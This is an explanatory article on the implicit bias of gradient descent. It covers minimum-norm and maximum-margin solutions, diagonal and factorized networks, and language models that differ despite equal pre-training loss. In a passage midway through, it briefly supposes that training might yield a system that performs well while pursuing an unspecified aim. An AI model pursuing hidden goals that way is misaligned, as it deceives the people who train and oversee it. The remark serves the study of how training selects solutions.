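# Implicit bias of gradient descent: which of many equally good predictors does training select?

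## Why the training loss does not single out one network

The implicit bias of gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others when the training objective ranks them all equally. Modern networks have far more adjustable numbers than their training data can determine, so a great many different networks would get the same training score. These networks can behave quite differently after training, and researchers disagree about why training produces one rather than another.

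A neural network is a function made of simple layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The entries of these matrices and vectors are the network's weights. Once the weights are set, the network is a predictor, a rule that turns inputs into outputs or probabilities. For example, a language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (word or word fragment) that might come next.

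The loss measures how badly a predictor does on the training data. For predicted probabilities, the usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true outcome. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating a small step, w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that slope from a small random batch of examples. Many training runs also use weight decay, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines as an added penalty proportional to the squared norm of the weights (here, the sum of their squares).

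A network is overparameterized when it has enough weights to fit its training data in many different ways. Fitting n examples exactly means solving n equations whose unknowns are the weights, and a network may have far more weights than examples. Levine cites a result that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 small color images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights, a small number by present standards.

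We call two networks loss-equivalent if they reach the same training loss. Weight decay is an explicit preference among such networks because it is written into the objective. It cannot fully explain why trained networks generalize, because, as Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, networks seem to do well on new data even without an explicit penalty. Implicit bias is the preference that comes from the training procedure alone. Inductive bias is a broader term for the preference of the whole setup, including architecture, initialization, optimizer and data order.

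### One best prediction, endlessly many weights

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a predictor has only to output a probability p of heads. Its expected log loss is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7, and the second derivative is positive everywhere, so the loss has a single minimum at the true probability. The loss there is about 0.611 rather than zero because the coin is random.

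The same result holds beyond coins. The log loss is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value has a single minimum, at the true distribution (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025). *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives a one-line proof. Let q be the true distribution and f the predicted one. The extra loss from predicting f instead of q is the average, under q, of −ln(f/q). Since −ln is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is at least −ln of the average of f/q. The average of f/q is 1, so the extra loss is at least −ln 1 = 0, with equality only when f = q.

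Suppose the predictor computes its probability from two weights, p = sigmoid(a × b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is 0.7 whenever a × b = ln(7/3), about 0.847. Infinitely many pairs (a, b) satisfy this equation, including approximately (1, 0.847), (2, 0.424) and (−1, −0.847), and together they form the two branches of a hyperbola.

The loss is also not convex in the weights, though it is convex in p. Both (0.92, 0.92) and (−0.92, −0.92) are optimal, but at their midpoint, (0, 0), p = 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.693. A convex function cannot rise between two minima. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a neural network's squared-error loss is convex in the vector of predictions but generally not in the weights, because the map from weights to predictions is nonlinear.

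The pair that training reaches depends on the starting point, and in so small a model we can show this with algebra. The slope of the loss in a is (p − 0.7)b, and in b it is (p − 0.7)a. If gradient descent takes very small steps, a² − b² never changes, because a² and b² change by equal amounts. A run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) therefore ends at (0.92, 0.92), while a run that starts at (2, 0) ends near (2.04, 0.41).

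SGD behaves differently because it updates on one toss at a time. If e is the error on that toss (p − 1 after heads, p after tails), each update multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²e². Each toss is either 1 or 0, never 0.7, so e never settles at zero, and with modest step sizes a² − b² keeps shrinking for as long as training continues. SGD therefore drifts along the hyperbola, with some jitter around it, toward weights of equal size. Weight decay also favors equal weights, because they have the smallest sum of squares on the curve, but it shifts p slightly away from 0.7. The same network trained on the same data can therefore end at visibly different weights, depending only on the training procedure.

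### What the best prediction leaves open

The coin predictor always faces the same question, but a real predictor faces many inputs, and its expected loss is an average weighted by how often each input occurs. An input that never occurs has no weight, so the predictor can output anything there without changing the loss. This freedom is easy to see in linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every optimal setting of the weights for a two-layer linear network. Its formula for the first matrix contains an arbitrary term that acts only on input directions absent from the training data.

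Even a more ambitious training target can leave some answers undetermined. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training toward a single target for every query, the Bayesian posterior, which consists of the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a dataset. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the same programme, points out that when a query is conditioned on an impossible event, the probability is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. It proposes excluding such queries.

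Finite data allow even more networks to reach the same training loss, because the loss depends only on their outputs at the training inputs. If each training input appears once, with one label, the loss is lowest when the predictor puts all its probability on that label, whatever it predicts for other inputs. Even with unlimited data covering every possible input, minimizing the loss would determine the network's outputs but not how it computes them.

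### Three kinds of difference behind an equal loss

Arguments about what training selects often slide between three situations, which call for different evidence.

Two networks can have equal training loss and differ on new inputs. In a common example, which Levine retells, a video game agent was trained on levels where the target was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right rather than to go to the target, and the difference showed only once the target moved. Ordinary testing does not catch this, because a held-out test set comes from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how the standard pipeline approves a predictor using held-out data, even though other predictors that would do equally well on that data generalize differently once the data shift.

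Two networks can also compute the same function on every input by different internal steps. The pairs (1, 0.847) and (2, 0.424) are about the smallest possible example. No test of outputs can tell such networks apart, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to understand how a network works or train it further.

Finally, two networks can have the same loss, above the minimum, and make different errors. For the coin, predicting heads with probability 0.5, which is too low, gives an expected loss of 0.693, and so does predicting it with probability 0.858, which is too high. With many inputs, networks with the same loss can differ in more ways. For example, one may be poor at arithmetic and another at French.

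This last situation is common. Statisticians call it predictive multiplicity or the Rashomon effect, and companies that replace one model with another call it churn, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which covers medical uses, cites a rough rule that independently trained models disagree at a rate about equal to their error rate. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of cases would never disagree if they made the same mistakes, and would disagree on 18% of cases if their mistakes were independent. Under the rule they disagree on about 10%, so roughly half of each model's mistakes are its own. For a patient whose case is among that 10%, the prediction depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

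Language models show a similar spread. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differ between models with different seeds during training. The models first converge sharply, then diverge sharply, then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster and the smaller ones never do, which suggests that scale may reduce differences between seeds, at least for predictions on ordinary text. Rare words and content words converge less reliably than common ones. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 training runs to an existing suite of small models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They changed only the seed, but could still identify some runs as outliers.

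### Language models with equal pre-training loss

Pre-training is the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and developers commonly compare models by their pre-training loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this practice in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text from sources whose true probabilities they could compute, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach, and they trained models until they had almost reached it.

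On text from a random artificial grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196. A transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with 235 million weights reached 3.204 when trained with AdamW, a widely used relative of SGD. Liu and colleagues then trained the same architecture with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks without changing its pre-training loss, and it reached 3.206. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal features to identify hidden parts of the grammar. The normal network scored 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on a harder one, while the network trained with the extra objective scored 83.1% and 42.3%. A hypothetical lookup table whose internal features are just the correct probabilities achieves the lowest possible loss by construction, but scored 71.2% and 39.7%.

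The test uses internal features, so this result concerns how networks compute as much as what they output. The lookup table, for example, has flawless outputs but the worst features of the three for the new tasks. The sabotage shows only that bad solutions exist at almost the same loss. The evidence of an implicit bias is that ordinary training avoids them and that, in the same study, accuracy on the new tasks kept rising after the pre-training loss had stopped falling.

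Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation based on flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights shift slightly. They proved, under some regularity conditions, that SGD with a small step size drifts along the set of minima toward flatter ones. The cause is the same as in the coin model: text is unpredictable, so individual batches keep moving the weights even at the minimum. For the coin, the flattest optimal pairs are exactly the equal-sized ones toward which SGD drifts. Curvature, by a standard measure, was 8.0 for the normal network and 19.3 for the sabotaged one. This is a correlation, and the sabotage could have caused both the sharpness and the poor features.

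The study's main limit was its use of artificial datasets, since a model of real text does not get near its lowest possible loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied realistic pre-training in *Nexus*, with models of up to 3 billion weights. In their method, a copy of the model takes a small step after each batch, and the optimizer then uses the copy's total displacement as the gradient for one ordinary AdamW update. On average, this favors weights at which different batches have similar gradients, although the loss does not include this preference.

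| Model | Training | Pre-training loss | Average benchmark accuracy | Grade-school math (GSM8k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | AdamW | 1.826 | 21.9% | 18% |
| 1 billion weights | AdamW with Nexus | 1.826 | 23.6% | 20% |
| 3 billion weights | AdamW | 1.606 | 37.1% | 44% |
| 3 billion weights | AdamW with Nexus | 1.602 | 40.3% | 59% |

The 15-point gain in grade-school math is striking because the losses differ by only 0.004, but it is also the largest gain of the set. At 3 billion weights, two of the eight benchmarks did not change, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 32.8% to 29.6%, so single scores deserve some caution. The averages rose at both sizes. These models are well above the lowest possible loss, so part of the gain may come from making different errors on the training distribution rather than from extrapolating differently beyond it.

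Other recent work finds that the model with the higher loss can even perform better. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a model with 1 billion weights reached a pre-training loss of 2.609 with light weight decay and 2.706 with ten times as much, yet the second version did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after further training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that shrinking the step size toward the end of pre-training lowers the loss but often brings no advantage after fine-tuning. Lower loss still tends to go with better performance overall, but performance also depends a good deal on other things.

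There are three competing explanations for what determines which network training selects from the many with the same loss: the geometry of the optimizer's steps; the mapping from weights to functions, which gives some functions a far larger share of weight space than others; and the order in which a network learns the patterns in its data. The dispute matters because a system might do well in training while pursuing an aim that nobody specified. Arguments for and against the claim that training will produce such systems depend on which of these networks it selects.

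## The view that the optimizer selects: minimum-norm solutions in regression

The case that the optimizer selects the predictor is strongest in linear regression, where we can work out in advance which solution gradient descent will reach. A linear regression model predicts w · x, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Even when the model is overparameterized, gradient descent from a given starting point always reaches the same solution.

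### Why gradient descent ends at the nearest solution

Let the training inputs be x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors, L(w) = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is

∇L(w) = Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each term in the gradient is a number (the error on one example) times that example's input, so every step moves w by some combination of the training inputs. If training starts at zero, w is always such a combination, or in mathematical terms, w stays in the span of the data.

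Suppose training reaches zero loss at w*, and let w′ be any other solution. Both make the same predictions on the training inputs, so their difference z = w′ − w* is perpendicular to every input xᵢ. It is therefore also perpendicular to w*, which is a linear combination of the inputs. By Pythagoras, ‖w′‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖z‖², so w* has a smaller l2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) than any other solution. If training starts at a nonzero point w₀, the same argument applies to the displacement w* − w₀, and training ends at the solution nearest to w₀.

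This proof does not use the step size. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that the endpoint is also the same for SGD with any batch size and, when started from zero, for gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. Zhao shows that the best solution under a squared-norm penalty (weight decay) approaches the same w* as the penalty shrinks to zero, so gradient descent here acts like an infinitesimal amount of weight decay, even though the loss has no penalty term.

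If the training data is a single example with input (1, 2) and label 5, the solutions are the points on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. From (0, 0), gradient descent can only move along the direction (1, 2), so it ends at (c, 2c) with 5c = 5, which is (1, 2). From (3, 0), it ends at (3 + c, 2c) with 3 + 5c = 5, which is (3.4, 0.8). Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.4.

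### Other update rules reach other solutions

The solution (1, 2) is the smallest only if we measure size by the l2 norm. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and its smallest solution is (0, 2.5), because a unit of w₂ changes the prediction twice as much as a unit of w₁. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, and its smallest solution is (5/3, 5/3), because lowering either weight would require raising the other. One could call any of these solutions the simplest, since the l1 solution uses only one input and the l-infinity solution weights both equally.

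Familiar update rules reach the other two. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which here is always w₂, so from zero it ends at (0, 2.5). Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope and changes every weight by the same amount, so it ends at (5/3, 5/3). AdamW without weight decay also ends there, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in its formula. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's slope by a running measure of that slope's size, which cancels the factor of two between the slopes.

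On slightly larger problems, such rules do not always find the smallest solution in their own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues tried two equations in three unknowns with an update rule based on the l4/3 norm, which lies between l1 and l2. The endpoint depended on the step size, and even with tiny steps it was not the solution of least l4/3 norm. Coordinate descent can also miss the solution of least l1 norm.

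A cleaner rule holds for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent. The user picks a convex function ψ, called the potential, and each step is

∇ψ(w_new) = ∇ψ(w) − η∇L(w).

With ψ(w) = ½‖w‖², ∇ψ(w) is just w, and this is ordinary gradient descent. For other potentials it is ∇ψ(w), rather than w, that moves by combinations of the training inputs. The earlier argument then carries over with a different measure of distance, the Bregman divergence

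D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀) · (w − w₀),

which is the gap at w between ψ and its tangent at w₀. If mirror descent reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution with the smallest divergence from its start. For example, the entropy potential Σ (wᵢ ln wᵢ − wᵢ) leads to updates that multiply positive weights instead of adding to them. On w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, starting from (1, 1), it ends at about (1.35, 1.82), whereas gradient descent from the same point ends at (1.4, 1.8). To say that training prefers simple solutions is therefore to say very little until one names the geometry.

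### Diagonal networks and the size of the starting weights

Networks differ from linear regression because their weights multiply one another. The simplest example is a diagonal linear network, in which each input passes through its own separate chain of weights. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies a version that multiplies input i by a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², where u and v are the trained weights. This network can represent the same predictors as linear regression. All the weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero whatever α is.

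Woodworth and colleagues analyzed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. If it reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution that minimizes

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so with a large α the network ends near the least l2 solution. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|, and as α shrinks to zero Q becomes proportional to the l1 norm. On our equation the formula gives βᵢ = 2α² sinh(s xᵢ), with s set so that the example fits:

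| Starting size α | β₁ | β₂ | Growth of u₁ | Growth of u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | ×1.003 | ×1.005 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | ×1.25 | ×1.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | ×3.9 | ×16 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | ×13 | ×158 |

The last two columns show why the starting size matters. With α = 10, no weight grows by more than about half a percent. For changes this small, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀). Training then amounts to linear regression with the slopes ∇f(w₀) as fixed features, so the least l2 theorem applies. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training.

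With α = 0.01 the features change a great deal. The slope of the output with respect to uᵢ is 2uᵢxᵢ, so as u₂ grows, the network becomes more sensitive to the second input and u₂ grows faster still, while u₁ falls behind. This is the rich or feature-learning regime, and here it yields a sparse solution, with most coefficients at or near zero. Sparsity can greatly improve generalization. Woodworth and colleagues note that if only r of d inputs matter, the l1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalize, while the l2 solution needs on the order of d.

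The starting weights may have to be extremely small to get close to the l1 solution. For w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, an α of about 0.006 brings β₁ down to 0.01. For w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 5, where the two inputs are almost equally useful, the same formula gives a required α of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Deeper diagonal networks get close to the l1 solution from much larger starting weights. In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initializations lie right at the edge of the kernel regime, so practical training may often fall between the two extremes.

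In linear regression, gradient descent finds the solution nearest to its start in weight space. That rule does not explain the bias here, because Woodworth and colleagues calculated what it would imply for β and got a different function from Q. The bias is not equivalent to weight decay either. In a diagonal network of depth D, penalizing the squared norm of the weights amounts to penalizing Σ |βᵢ|^(2/D), which favors sparsity more strongly as depth increases, while gradient flow from tiny weights tends to the l1 solution at every depth.

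The solution that training selects depends partly on the architecture, since rewriting each coefficient as uᵢ² − vᵢ² changed the solution without changing the update rule. But the optimizer also matters when the architecture is fixed. Vardi describes diagonal networks on which gradient descent minimizes the l1 norm with large steps and the l2 norm with small steps. Adding fresh random noise to the labels at each SGD step also produces sparse solutions from large starting weights. The mapping from weights to functions is the same across such runs, so it cannot alone explain why their solutions differ.

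Later work extends these results and identifies some of their limits. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that when the two layers have separate weights, a lopsided initialization can keep a diagonal network near the kernel regime even if the weights are very small. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that deep diagonal networks and a broader class of two-layer ones minimize a modified l1 norm as the initial weights shrink to zero. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) handles finite steps by treating gradient descent as mirror descent with a small perturbation. However, *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) observes that some parameterizations of a linear model correspond to no potential, and these have no comparable formula.

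### Matrix factorization: norm or rank?

Linear networks with full weight matrices can mix their inputs. Researchers usually study these networks through matrix completion, the task of filling in a table's missing entries from the known ones. They represent the table as a product of two matrices, W = W₂W₁, and train both by gradient descent.

Many tables fit the known entries, and one natural preference is for a table of low rank. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows, so in a rank-1 table every row is a multiple of a single row. Rank also equals the number of nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. It relates to rank roughly as the l1 norm relates to the number of nonzero weights.

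Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, generated symmetric 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 and used gradient descent to reconstruct each one from 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries, and the model did not limit the rank. Gradient descent with small steps and a start near zero still reconstructed the matrices well, and its solutions had close to the smallest possible nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, in the limit of tiny steps and tiny starting weights, gradient descent reaches exactly the solution of least nuclear norm. They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Diagonal matrices commute, and for them the conjecture reduces to the l1 result.

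Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found reason to doubt that gradient descent on matrix factorizations minimizes the nuclear norm. They extended the proof for commuting measurements to products of any number of matrices, which suggested that depth should make no difference. Yet when they completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from few known entries, products of three or four matrices did much better than products of two. They compared solutions at depths two and three, and with few known entries neither depth minimized the nuclear norm. The solutions instead had lower effective rank (a continuous version of rank), especially at depth three. With many known entries, the solutions of least nuclear norm and least rank coincide, so those experiments cannot distinguish between the two preferences.

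Their analysis of the training path explains the role of depth. In a product of N matrices, a singular value of size σ grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N). If one singular value is ten times another and the loss gradient is equally strong along both, the larger one grows 10 times as fast at depth two and about 22 times as fast at depth three. A few singular values therefore become large while the rest are still close to zero, and training may fit the data before the rest grow.

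*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a 2 × 2 problem in which a preference for small norm conflicts with a preference for low rank. The known entries are w₁₂ = 1, w₂₁ = 1 and w₂₂ = 0, and the model has to fill in w₁₁. The nuclear norm and the l2 norm of the entries are both smallest at w₁₁ = 0. Every exact solution has rank 2, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as w₁₁ grows.

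The outcome depends on the determinant, w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁. Every exact solution has determinant −1. But under gradient flow with balanced layers, the determinant never changes sign, and under common random initializations it starts positive half the time. In those runs w₁₁w₂₂ must stay greater than w₁₂w₂₁. As the loss falls, w₁₂w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so w₁₁ has to grow without limit. When w₂₂ has fallen to 0.01, w₁₁ is around 100 or more. Every norm of the matrix goes to infinity while its effective rank falls toward 1.

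This means that gradient flow cannot be minimizing the nuclear norm or any other norm here. If the known zero is replaced by a small nonzero number, the norms can stay finite, but Razin and Cohen show that they still end far above their minimum when the determinant starts with the unfavorable sign. Their proof assumes that the loss reaches zero, which they prove for two layers and a particular initialization and observe more generally in experiments.

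*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) refuted the original conjecture with a 4 × 4 example in which gradient flow does converge to a finite solution. The known entries are 1s and 100s. One solution has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400, with no entry above 100. Gradient flow from infinitesimal weights instead converges to a solution with rank 1 and nuclear norm 20,002, in which some of the missing entries are 10,000. This is the simplest solution by rank, but it would seem very odd to someone who expected the missing entries to resemble the known ones.

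Rank thus describes these results better than any norm does, but training does not minimize rank in all neural networks. Vardi reports that gradient flow on squared error does not minimize the rank of the weight matrices in simple two-layer ReLU networks. Low-rank products may also be common among random factorizations that fit the data, in which case gradient descent would account for less of the bias toward low rank.

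### How far norms describe nonlinear networks

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w · x), and the exact theorem fails even for a single such unit. An example on which the unit outputs zero contributes nothing to the gradient, so the path of training determines which examples influence the weights. Vardi recounts a proof that, for a single ReLU unit, there is no nontrivial function of the weights that gradient flow from zero minimizes on every dataset. An approximate version of the theorem does hold, with the solution's l2 norm at most twice the smallest possible. With an activation that always increases, such as leaky ReLU, a single unit still ends at the nearest solution.

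Those are worst-case statements, and the counterexample has only three data points in three dimensions. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied more typical data with very many dimensions, where random inputs are almost perpendicular to one another. Their models had one or two ReLU units and were trained with finite steps. The set of examples on which each unit is active soon stops changing, and the unit then behaves like a linear model. For n examples with d independent inputs of equal variance, the distance between the final weights and the least l2 solution is of order √(n/d), which shrinks as d grows. But if the labels keep a fixed size, the norm of the least l2 solution shrinks at about the same rate, so the distance need not become small relative to the weights.

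For wider networks, the best results concern exactly perpendicular inputs. Earlier work had shown that a two-layer ReLU network with small starting weights reaches the minimum l2 norm on such data, but only if the number of units is exponential in the number of examples, n. For 64 examples, that is on the order of 2⁶⁴ units, or about 18 billion billion. Below roughly that width, the network almost always fails to reach the minimum. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) proved that the final norm is still within a constant factor of the minimum once the width exceeds a small multiple of log n. In their illustration, six units fitted 64 examples. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time another unit became active and fitted another group of examples.

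More general results give less support to norm-based explanations. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, outside the kernel regime, the limit of gradient flow differs from the network of least l2 norm that fits the data. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a review, cites recent research suggesting that only several kinds of implicit bias acting together can explain how deep nonlinear networks generalize. The l2 norm still predicts which solution training selects fairly well for small ReLU networks on well-behaved data, but nobody has found a norm that does so for deep networks in general.

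### What the theorems assume and describe

Most of these theorems assume that training reaches zero loss, and then identify the solution it reaches. Many also assume infinitely small steps, and the most precise ones hold only in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. The loss must also have its minimum at a finite prediction, as squared error does. In classification with the log loss, a network that labels every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, so there is no final point to describe. Language-model pre-training is even further from meeting these conditions, because its loss stays well above zero.

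The theorems for linear networks also identify only the function the network computes, given by the coefficients β or the matrix W, and not how the layers produce it. Suppose W = W₂W₁, and let R be any rotation. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ leaves W and the norm of each factor unchanged, but every hidden unit may now compute a different mixture of the inputs. The result of Town and colleagues does bound the total size of the weights, but two networks with weights of the same total size can have quite different internal workings.

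## The view that the optimizer selects: maximum-margin solutions in classification

The direction of a classifier's weights can converge even when the weights never stop growing. For a linear classifier, this direction alone determines the decisions. We can work it out in advance, and it differs between optimizers.

### Why the weights grow without limit

Suppose a linear classifier gives each input the score w · x and chooses between two classes, labeled +1 and −1, by the sign of the score. If we multiply every training input by its label, a correct decision always means a positive score, w · xᵢ > 0. The log loss then becomes the logistic loss,

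L(w) = Σ ln(1 + e^(−w · xᵢ)).

The data are linearly separable if some vector w* gives every example a positive score. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that no finite weights minimize the loss on such data. The slope of the loss in the direction w* is

−Σ (w* · xᵢ) / (1 + e^(w · xᵢ)).

Every term in the sum is positive, so the slope is negative at every finite w and the loss can always fall further. Gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient to zero, which can happen here only if the weights grow without limit.

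A single example is enough to show how fast they grow. Let m = w · x be its score. Once m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and under gradient flow

dm/dt = ‖x‖² e^(−m), so m ≈ ln(‖x‖² t),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The score grows like ln t while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Each additional unit of score takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

### Why the closest examples determine the direction

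With several examples, each one contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−w · xᵢ). Suppose the weights have size g, and two examples score g and 2g. The example with the lower score has e^g times as much influence. At g = 1 this factor is 2.7, and at g = 10 it is about 22,000. As the weights grow, the updates come almost entirely from the support vectors, which are the examples with the lowest scores and lie closest to the decision boundary.

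The starting weights and all the early updates become negligible as the total grows. The limiting direction must therefore be a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. Scale it so that the support vectors score exactly 1, and it satisfies the optimality conditions of this problem:

minimize ‖w‖² subject to w · xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The problem is convex, so any vector that satisfies these conditions solves it. Finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 is equivalent to fixing the size of the weights and maximizing the lowest score. The solution ŵ is therefore the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its closest training example. Soudry and colleagues proved that w(t) equals ŵ ln t plus a remainder that grows no faster than ln ln t.

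In linear regression the endpoint depends on the starting weights, but here the limit is the same for every start and every sufficiently small step size. The limit does depend on the loss having an exponential tail. Vardi notes that losses with slower-decaying tails, such as polynomial ones, produce a different bias.

### How slowly the margin improves

For almost every dataset, the distance between the normalized weights and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps. The gap between the current margin and the maximum margin shrinks at the same rate, so halving it requires squaring t. Compared with its value after a thousand steps, the gap takes until about step one million to halve and step one trillion to quarter, by which time the loss has fallen by a factor of a billion.

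Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network (a standard image classifier) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images, for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

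The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. Growing weights explain both changes. They make the network more confident about every image, including those it gets wrong, and the log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier. But the last 3,600 epochs lowered the error by only 0.2 percentage points.

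A classifier can generalize well long before it gets close to the maximum-margin limit. Vardi describes a proof by Shamir that gradient descent needs far fewer steps to achieve a large enough margin on enough of the examples.

### What carries over to neural networks

Many ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights θ by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is usually the number of layers. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies the normalized margin of such networks, which is the lowest score divided by ‖θ‖^L. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The loss then falls slightly faster than 1/t, and the norm of the weights grows like (ln t)^(1/L).

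The direction of the weights tends toward that of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of minimizing ‖θ‖² while keeping every score at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, much as a point of zero slope does in an unconstrained problem. For linear classifiers, a KKT point is always the global optimum. The network problem is not convex, so its KKT points may be only local optima or not optima at all.

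*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a counterexample with two hidden ReLU units and two inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both in the positive class. Suppose that initially the first unit is active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither. The second unit never receives a gradient, so the first must produce the output for both inputs. When we scale the limiting direction of the weights so that both inputs score 1, the squared weights sum to 8. A network that used one unit for each input would need only about 3.9. The limit is not even a local optimum, because shifting a little of the output to the second unit lowers the norm. With inputs that point in more nearly opposite directions, the ratio between the two norms can be arbitrarily large.

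If the units point in random directions, the chance of this start is about 0.6%, counting both ways of assigning the two roles. But the result still holds under small changes to the inputs, and Vardi and colleagues found similar failures in diagonal and convolutional networks. Fully connected linear networks do reach the global optimum at any depth. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is at least a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every training example.

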